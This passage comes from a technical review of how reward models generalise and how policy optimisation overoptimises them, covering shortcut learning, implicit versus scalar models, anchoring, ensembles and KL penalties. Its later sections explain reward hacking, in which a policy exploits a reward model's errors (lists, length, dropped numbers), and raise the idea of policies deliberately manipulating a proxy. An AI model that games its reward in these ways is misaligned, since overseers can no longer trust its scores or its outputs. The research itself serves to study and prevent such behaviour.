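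CausalRM raised average accuracy from 59.7 to 62.3 per cent on four unfamiliar dialogue datasets and from 70.6 to 72.3 per cent on familiar ones. Its advantage was larger when the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. When they tested with the phrase spread evenly across both kinds of answer, the ordinary reward model scored 11.4 points lower than it had after clean training, while CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower.

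The adversary is an unlikely explanation for this. A shortcut predicts people's choices in the training data, so an adversary that drives predictive information out of the second part leaves the shortcut in the first, where the score can use it. The limit on information is a better candidate, since an existing method with such a limit but no adversary lost only 4.0 points. Such a limit can favour compact signals over elaborate ones, regardless of which ones people care about.

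Deciding case by case which features are relevant is a more promising response. Crome's list of qualities depends on the question, so brevity can count for one prompt and not for another. But the list reflects a language model's opinion of what should matter, which may differ from the users'. People can also state the reasons for their preferences, which in principle can distinguish a reader who likes numbered steps from one who barely notices them. Hwang and colleagues have tested stated reasons only in simulation, so we don't yet know how well the method works with reasons that people write themselves.

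Preference models may have some tendencies before they are trained on comparisons. For example, the tendency to favour predictable text on the GENIES tests may come from pretraining. If so, cleaning the comparison data would do little to remove it.

The remedies also rely on a fixed relation between the relevant qualities and the reward, which Srivastava and colleagues assume would be the same with different annotators or a different source of answers. This assumption is reasonable when the writing style changes but the purpose does not. It fails for the user who liked Socratic questions until she became a chief executive. The difference between probing questions and a direct framework matters to her, but a developer might easily classify it as style. A reward model trained to ignore that difference would misjudge her preferences both before and after the promotion.

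## Third view: the pretrained model can judge, and preference training disturbs it

Training on mathematics comparisons made one of Clymer and colleagues' models much worse at judging answers about personality traits than it had been before any preference training. According to the third view, this is typical. A language model learns from so much text in pretraining that it can already judge many new situations before preference training begins. Preference training has to bring that ability out, but can easily damage it. How well a reward model transfers then depends on how developers compute the score from the language model and how far training moves the model from its starting point.

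"Pretrained" is a loose term here, because most of these experiments start from models that a developer has already tuned to follow instructions, often using human preferences. The claim is about a model's ability before it trains on a particular set of comparisons.

### Scores from internal states and scores from word probabilities

Scalar and implicit reward models can share a language model, data and loss, and any difference in how they transfer must then come from how they compute the score. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The scalar model won only 52 per cent of head-to-head tests on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, but more than 90 per cent on other datasets. Across five shifted settings, the implicit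 models' accuracy was lower by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most.

An implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, even though its score comes from the probability of writing a response. This result, from Razin and colleagues, contradicts the popular explanation that the task is harder for implicit models because they must learn both. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would then do so about once in 45,000, which is still too rare to be useful for writing answers.

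They confirmed this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the scalar model's 98.0, but never produced a valid route.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from what one training step does to a response that is not in the training data. Let $h(y)$ be the language model's internal state after it has read the prompt and response $y$. A scalar model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h(y)$. If training adjusts only those weights, one step on a comparison between $y^+$ and $y^-$ changes the score of an unseen response $\bar{y}$ by

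$$\Delta r(\bar{y}) = c \; h(\bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(y^+) - h(y^-)\big)$$

where $c$ is a positive number that is larger when the model gets the comparison wrong. The wording of $\bar{y}$ matters only through its internal state. Language models tend to give similar states to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains along with it.

An implicit model divides a fixed total of probability among different wordings. Suppose a prompt allows four one-word answers, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". A small training step raises the model's raw output for "Yes" by $\epsilon$ and lowers its raw output for "No" by $\epsilon$. The model then converts the raw outputs for all four answers into probabilities that add up to one.

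| Answer | Probability before | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | $+0.7\epsilon$ |
| Sure | 0.4 | $-0.3\epsilon$ |
| No | 0.1 | $-1.3\epsilon$ |
| Nope | 0.1 | $-0.3\epsilon$ |

Training on "Yes" and "No" lowers the implicit model's score for "Sure", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". It lowers the score for "Nope" by exactly as much, so the model still can't rank the two, however long the training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-word answers and fixed internal states. On pairs of unseen words, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent, while a scalar model can rank them correctly if its internal states separate good answers from bad.

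The implicit model can do worse than chance on longer answers. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still perfect, but the implicit models were correct about 2 per cent of the time.

They then trained all the weights of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

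| Training data | Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

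The scalar models do better when the wording changes, as the theory predicts. But when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, the implicit ones were 10 points more accurate. Razin and colleagues don't know why. The result doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, whose tests covered chat, instructions and summaries but not code or mathematical reasoning. A developer therefore has good reason to prefer a scalar model if the phrasing is likely to change, but should test both kinds if the subject is. After training on mathematics alone, neither kind could judge chat and code much better than chance, so choosing a different score can't make up for such narrow training.

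### Keeping the model close to its starting point

If preference training moves the language model too far, restraining it should improve transfer. Le and colleagues tested this in a setting where the labels are unreliable too. Their protocol imitates a future in which people can't judge AI output well, with a small model standing in for the people:

1. The researchers split the source data in half, and a small reward model, the weak teacher, trains on the original labels of one half.
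2. The teacher labels the other half, giving each comparison a probability instead of a plain win or loss.
3. A larger model, the strong student, trains only on the teacher's labels.
4. The researchers test teacher and student on held-out source comparisons and on other datasets that neither has trained on.

The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, each with Llama and Qwen models. They measured success with three differences in accuracy:

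- Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's accuracy on the source minus the teacher's.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is the same difference on the target.
- Net transfer score (NTS) is AOG minus any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the source.

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max(0, -\text{WRG})$$

An older measure divides the student's gain by the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on the original labels. When that gap was a quarter of a point, one student that lost 3.4 points scored −1,315 per cent.

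The new measures are easiest to follow in an example. The Llama models below were trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, and the target was the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. One student used SEAM, an existing method in which the strong model writes reasons based on general principles before the weak model chooses the label.

| Model | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% |
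| Student with SEAM | 58.36% | 62.91% |
| Student with anchoring | 77.60% | 61.15% |
| Strong model, original labels | 79.34% | 60.98% |

For SEAM, WRG is $58.36 - 74.03 = -15.67$ and AOG is $62.91 - 52.96 = 9.95$, so NTS is $9.95 - 15.67 = -5.72$. Yet the SEAM student was the most accurate of the four on the target. The negative score makes sense for a developer who needs the model in both situations. After an abrupt and permanent change, only target accuracy matters, so SEAM would be the better choice.

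Anchoring is Le and colleagues' own method. They keep a frozen copy of the strong model, and penalise the student when its internal states on the response tokens move away from those of the copy:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y^a, y^b\}} \frac{1}{dT_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\| h_t(y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(y) \big\|^2$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss against the teacher's probabilities, $y^a$ and $y^b$ are the two responses, $T_y$ is the number of tokens in a response, $d$ is how many numbers each internal state contains, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The default version applies the penalty to the last layer, just before the score, and adds about 14 per cent to training time.

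In the HelpSteer3 case, anchoring raised AOG from 1.46 with plain training to 8.19, and WRG from 1.71 to 3.57. Across all datasets and both model families, it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of WRG, AOG and NTS. That count slightly overstates its advantage, because rivals that lost accuracy on the source had a lower NTS as a result, while an anchored student never scored below its teacher on the source, so its NTS always equalled its AOG. On target accuracy alone, anchoring was best in 11 of 24 transfers.

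Simpler restraints also helped, which is good evidence for the general idea. With the same HelpSteer3 student, stopping training early raised AOG on HH-RLHF to 3.80, and penalising changes in the weights instead of the internal states raised it to 4.16. On UltraFeedback, the penalty on weights beat anchoring, by 9.03 to 7.93. Le and colleagues also froze the finished students and trained a simple classifier on their internal states, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The classifier was 4.9 points more accurate on HH-RLHF with anchored states than with states from plain training, but only 0.9 points more accurate on UltraFeedback.

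Anchoring failed most clearly with Qwen, again when moving from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF. The student gained 0.33 points on the source but finished 2.61 points below its teacher on the target, and changing the strength or the layer of the penalty didn't fix this. A strong Qwen model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the weak teacher on this target, so bad labels weren't the cause. The SEAM student, however, beat the teacher by 8.2 points. The strong model could therefore help with these comparisons, but keeping its internal states close to the original was not enough to make it do so.

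The averages suggest that drift explains only a small part of poor transfer. A student with plain training was 6.37 points less accurate on the target than a strong model trained on the target's labels. Anchoring reduced this gap to 5.45 points. A strong model trained without anchoring on the source's original labels was still 5.22 points behind. Anchoring thus removed most of the extra loss caused by weak labels, but did little to reduce the loss from moving between datasets.

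This is an imperfect test of the third view. The weakest of the three penalties Le and colleagues tried worked best, so a still weaker one might do better. The best student had also moved more than at least one other, so some movement is useful. And since different people labelled the datasets under different rules, part of the 5.22 points may reflect real disagreement about what is helpful, which limiting movement would not remove.

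### Judges that write out their reasons

On the third view, generative reward models should transfer well, because explaining a judgement is close to what a language model already does. In Gureja and colleagues' translation test, generative models lost less accuracy than the other kinds, which fits this view. However, rewording can still change a generative model's judgement.

Developers also train generative models on comparisons, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this. A correct verdict earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound, and training on several subjects at once makes them interfere with one another. In its experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on mathematics alone lowered accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.9 to 68.9 per cent but raised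 accuracy on code from 86.8 to 91.6. Adding code and then safety data raised safety accuracy to 82.2 per cent but lowered mathematics from 96.4 to 92.6.

RM-OPD separates learning the subjects from combining them. The researchers first train three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety. A new student then writes its own judgements, and the specialist for that subject checks every token. The signal for a token is

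$$a = \ln q - \ln p$$

where $q$ is the probability the specialist gives to the token and $p$ is the student's. If the specialist gives a token 0.6 and the student 0.3, the signal is $+0.69$ and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is $-1.39$. The student therefore gets feedback on each step of its reasoning as well as on the verdict. Because mathematics judgements are much longer and would dominate training, the method also reweights the three subjects.

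Average accuracy on twelve tests in the three subjects rose from 65.5 per cent before training to 79.5 per cent after it. The gains outside those subjects were far smaller. The untrained model scored 59.4 per cent on ordinary chat, compared with 58.1 after mixed reinforcement learning and 61.0 after RM-OPD. RM-OPD beat mixed training by 5 to 7 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative or professional writing, but scored lower at comparing creative writing in pairs, with 65.0 per cent against 67.7.

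The third view predicts the drop on chat, but the drop is only 1.3 points. The gains of 14 points in the training domain and 1.6 points on chat also suggest that the method mostly avoids damage and adds little ability to judge subjects on which the model hasn't trained.

### Leaving the reward alone

Some robotics researchers use a pretrained model's general knowledge without retraining the reward. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush for an art class. At the next class, it finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a scrubber. A reward tied to paintbrushes gives no sensible score for clay. If the robot matches objects by appearance, it picks the scrubber, and if it matches them by name, it picks the toothbrush.

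GIFT uses a language model to compare the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes and describe the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the language model identifies which of them serve that intent. The system then treats each relevant object as the familiar one it corresponds to, so the clay counts as a paintbrush, and treats every other object as a distraction. The unchanged reward function can then score the new scene.

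Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the reward picked the behaviour a simulated person preferred. GIFT beat the best alternative by about 20 per cent on the two harder tasks and 7 per cent on the two easier ones. It also beat an alternative that used the same language model without first inferring an intent, so the inferred intent itself helped. They needed only three pairs of demonstrations to infer an intent, which makes the approach attractive when feedback is sparse.

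But a few demonstrations can fit several intents. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want art supplies in general or only painting supplies, and only the first would include the clay. Amin and colleagues say that the language model can choose the wrong level of generality, and that GIFT does not yet detect when its inference is uncertain. Their system also receives written descriptions of the objects, whereas a working robot would have to recognise them.

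*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model, which processes both images and text, instead of a trained reward function. The model estimates how far a robot in a video has got with its task. This measures progress rather than preference, so it is only indirect evidence about preference models, but it allows a comparison between specially trained judges and a general model on unfamiliar scenes.

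Simply asking the general model doesn't work well. In one trial, Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a short program that rewarded any change between frames, so all movement counted as progress. They suggest that training on human feedback makes such models less likely to challenge a user's assumptions, though they did not test this.

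In D&A, short for "describe and assess", the model first uses the video and the instruction to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. In a separate step, it describes what the robot does with them, without seeing the instruction or knowing which objects matter. Finally, it uses the instruction and the description to state what success would look like, then compares the description with that. In one test on an existing benchmark, leaving out the list of objects lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.46, below the 0.49 for asking the model directly, because the descriptions missed things that mattered.

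The researchers filmed 54 attempts at 14 new tasks, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. They measured how well each judge ordered good and bad attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. D&A with Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67. The best two judges trained on robot data scored 0.56 and 0.43. Simply asking Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.44, so much of D&A's advantage came from how the model was asked.

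This doesn't prove that robot training damaged the other judges, because they were built on Qwen models and so differ in the underlying model as well as the training. The test is also small, and the team that designed the method created it. On two existing benchmarks, D&A with Gemini 3 Flash was about level with the trained judges. Still, the results show that a strong general model can judge new scenes better than a specialised one if it is questioned well.

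### Do larger models remove the failure?

If most of the ability to judge comes from pretraining, better language models should make better reward models. An early estimate gave size only a modest role. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits the accuracy of reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data with

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^4}$$

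where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. Doubling the data added about twice as much accuracy as doubling the model. On a summarisation dataset, behaviour changed so sharply between small and large models that no simple formula fitted.

Newer work finds that the benefit of size depends on what the model has to judge. In Wang and colleagues' WorldPM experiments, larger models improved steadily on more of the tests with correct answers, such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge, while small models improved little or not at all on many of them. Size had no clear effect on tests of taste. Clymer and colleagues also found no average benefit from size on their probing shifts, but their models were much smaller.

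In the more recent D&A experiments, which covered 28 models from four families, more capable models were generally better at ordering robot attempts. D&A raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the new tasks from 0.67 to 0.79. On an existing benchmark of unfamiliar scenes, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.71 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the best trained judge. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Argon had been trained on that benchmark, because it did as well there when simply asked as it did with D&A. D&A still improved Argon's score on the new tasks.

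All these robot tasks have a right answer, as do the tests on which Wang and colleagues saw improvement. Larger models know more and notice more errors, so they should fail less often when good responses are hard to recognise. There is much less reason to expect size to help a model work out what a particular group of people wants.

In WorldPM, training on millions of forum comparisons made models better at catching flawed answers, which also complicates the claim that preference training does damage. When Wang and colleagues used these models as a starting point for training on smaller sets of human preferences, accuracy rose by more than 5 per cent on many tests. The benefit was greatest when there was little new data, with gains of over 10 per cent on some tests. Preference training on a huge and varied dataset can evidently improve general judgement. The damage in the other experiments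 probably comes from training on narrow data, which brings the third view quite close to the first.

### The starting point has its own leanings

A pretrained model judges with biases of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, using word lists that psychologists had developed to measure values. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about "agency" (roughly, competence and getting ahead), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about "communion" (roughly, warmth and getting along with others). A developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy or price therefore also chooses some of the reward model's values, probably without meaning to.

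This is a serious problem for methods that keep a model close to its starting point. Anchoring penalises any change in the internal states, whether the change would remove useful knowledge or an unwanted leaning. Le and colleagues measured accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a leaning towards agency or communion. Switching to a generative model or a well-designed prompt doesn't remove the leaning either, because the judgement still comes from the same language model.

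Developers could compare judges built on different base models and use scarce human labels on the response pairs where the judges disagree, since the answer there depends on the choice of base model. Agreement is only limited evidence that the judges are right, because language models trained on much the same text can share a bias.

Pretraining also can't supply a fact about someone that isn't in the text. A good language model can recognise a direct framework for a business decision and judge it well. It can predict that a new chief executive might want one, but many chief executives would rather have the probing questions. Only feedback from the particular executive can show which she prefers, and training must then be allowed to change the reward model enough to reflect her preference.

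## Fourth view: optimisation seeks out the model's errors

In the first three views, the new situation comes from outside, as a different language, subject or group of users. On the fourth view, developers cause the most damaging shift themselves by training a policy to score higher on the reward model. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training pushes the policy towards both kinds of response.

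Even without training, picking the highest-scoring response favours those that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The score of a random response is right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 too high. Training also leads the policy to write responses unlike any that people have compared, and the reward model's errors on these may be larger and may all be in the same direction. Eventually real quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and they call the policy's exploitation of the errors "reward hacking".

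### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell.

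Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The distance $d$ is $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi$ is the optimised policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further movement reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted both constants separately for each method. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which depends only on the number of responses, $n$.

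The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero and the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, with a gain of 1.25. The divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 5$, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

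Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, which means that within this range the larger policy was no better at finding the proxy's errors.

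Random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any rise in the proxy score that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of the rise in the proxy score reflects a real rise in the gold score. Such noise makes optimisation less effective, but it never makes the gold score fall. The gold score did fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A shortcut that did little harm in the training data can therefore do a lot of harm after optimisation.

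In these experiments the gold model is correct by definition, so if a policy exploits an error that the gold model and the proxy share, the result looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues doubted that their policies could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the others. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the responses relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by a divergence of at most $K$. The average gain $\Delta$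 over the starting policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In the proof, the starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average gain is zero. High rewards are rare, and a policy has to move far from its starting point to concentrate on rare responses. A policy that moves by $K$ can therefore gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and about $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best the policy picks the best labelled response, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

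Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves a fixed fraction of the bound, so the bound's general shape can't be improved. They advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The table sets $K$ equal to $\log(1 + 2pM)$ for three invented cases.

| Comparisons | Relevant share $p$ | Budget $K$ | Equivalent best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
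|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5.3 | about 550 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 1% | 7.6 | about 5,400 | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.1 | about 7 | 1.5σ |

With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can usefully choose from about ten times as many responses, but the largest possible gain rises by only about a fifth. The last row can represent an abrupt change that leaves very few of the labelled responses relevant. A developer who kept choosing the best of 550 responses after such a change would be optimising far harder than the labels justify. Under this model, it makes sense to optimise much less until new labels arrive.

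To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for one in $M$. The formula still fitted well after added noise changed a third of the labels.

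However, a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so for this proxy the test shows sharply diminishing returns but gives little support for the square root. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies. The theory also leaves out most of what makes reward models useful. It treats a response without a label as completely unknown, but none of the test responses had labels, so the whole gain came from generalisation. The theory represents generalisation only through $p$, which nobody knows how to measure for a real model. Finding the peak also required gold scores, which a developer doesn't have.

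### When responses leave the training data

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the harm from the policy's movement separately from other sources of error. They use "reward shift" for the mismatch between the responses that trained the reward model and those the policy now writes. If true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

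$$C(\theta)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. $D_\theta$ is the probability of a prompt–response pair under the policy, and $D_{\text{train}}$ is its probability in the training data. The coefficient $C(\theta)$ is 1 when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the policy favours responses that were rare in training.

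In the earlier example, the policy goes from opening one answer in ten with an apology to opening nine in ten that way. If the starting policy wrote the training responses, $C(\theta)$ is about 2.8, so a typical training error of 0.1 can become an average error of up to 0.28. If the starting policy had opened only one answer in a thousand with an apology, $C(\theta)$ would be about 28 and the bound would exceed the whole range of the reward. The KL divergence between the two policies is 1.8 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, so it roughly triples while the possible error grows tenfold.

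Tang and colleagues also show that $C(\theta)$ is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. If new users' prompts contribute a factor of 3 and optimisation another 3, $C(\theta)$ can be as high as 9. An abrupt change in prompts therefore makes a given amount of optimisation more dangerous.

This worst-case bound is pessimistic because, unlike connectivity in the first view, $C(\theta)$ does not account for how the reward model generalises to unfamiliar responses. If the policy generates a response that never occurs in the training distribution, the bound is infinite, even if the reward model scores that response correctly. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting comparisons of responses closer to those the policy now generates, but they do not derive a rule for how many to collect.

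### Checking with a second reward model or a new agent

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers used a check that needs no gold model. They split their comparisons in half and fitted one preference model, the "train" model, to one half and a "test" model to the other. They then trained policies against the train model and scored them with both models. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Larger preference models were more robust.

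The gap probably understates the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that both preference models started from language models with the same pretraining, so they may share errors. At each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same comparisons. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models also scored the chosen responses higher when they shared a pretraining run with the model that chose them. A test model that shares its pretraining with the train model will therefore miss some of the train model's errors.

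In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a finished reward model can train a new agent. They first trained an agent and a reward model together in simulated tasks, using comparisons of the agent's behaviour. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent from scratch, and measured the new agent's true reward.

In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Giving the first agent more practice between rounds of labelling, with the same number of comparisons, made it run better but made agents trained afterwards run worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a practised agent produces comparisons mostly between good attempts, so the reward model learns little about how a bad attempt becomes a better one, which is the guidance an untrained agent needs.

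A reward model that works well with one policy may therefore fail with another. A developer who replaces the policy's base model but keeps the old reward model runs a similar risk. However, the evidence comes from simple tasks, and extra practice had no clear effect in a second task, which was set on a grid.

### Keeping the policy close

The usual precaution is a KL penalty on the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

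A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also limit how much the policy improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation against a single reward model, and this significantly lowered the policy's final gold score. The penalty discourages movement towards better responses as much as movement towards overrated ones. It also keeps the policy near its starting point, which can be the wrong place because the starting policy often isn't the one that wrote the compared responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that many methods based on such penalties still allow reward hacking.

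The way developers compute the penalty can also weaken it. They estimate it from sampled responses, using the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, and often cap extreme values to keep training stable. Beyond the cap, a response can become still more likely without adding to the penalty, so the penalty does less to restrain the responses that have moved furthest. Tang and colleagues show that the resulting error doesn't shrink with more samples. They recommend a cap that affects a smaller share of responses as the number of prompts grows. With one response per prompt and 95 per cent confidence, their rule would cap about 19 per cent of responses for 1,000 prompts and 6 per cent for 10,000.

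### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If one of them wrongly gives it a high score, the others may not. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The first takes their mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

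Suppose five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The mean favours the first response, 3 to 2.5, probably because one model made a mistake. The two cautious methods both choose the second response. Its lowest score is 2.5, compared with 2 for the first, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ its score after the penalty is 2.5, compared with 1.

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies with different random seeds on labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, choosing from up to 12,500 responses, the final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher with ensembles than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the proxies'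 scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with real preference data and a wider choice of ensembles. Bradley–Terry training allows each model to add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt, so the lowest or middle score across models may reflect these constants more than the responses. They therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

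A larger reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts chosen by a single reward model above those of the unoptimised policy 85.3 per cent of the time. Using an ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and using five with different pretraining runs raised it to 90 per cent. The ensemble with different pretraining runs also overoptimised least in reinforcement learning, but it takes more compute because the language model has to be pretrained five times.

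Even these ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained them. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality. When it was trained for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. In every case the ensemble members rewarded the same change, so a cautious method had no disagreement to penalise.

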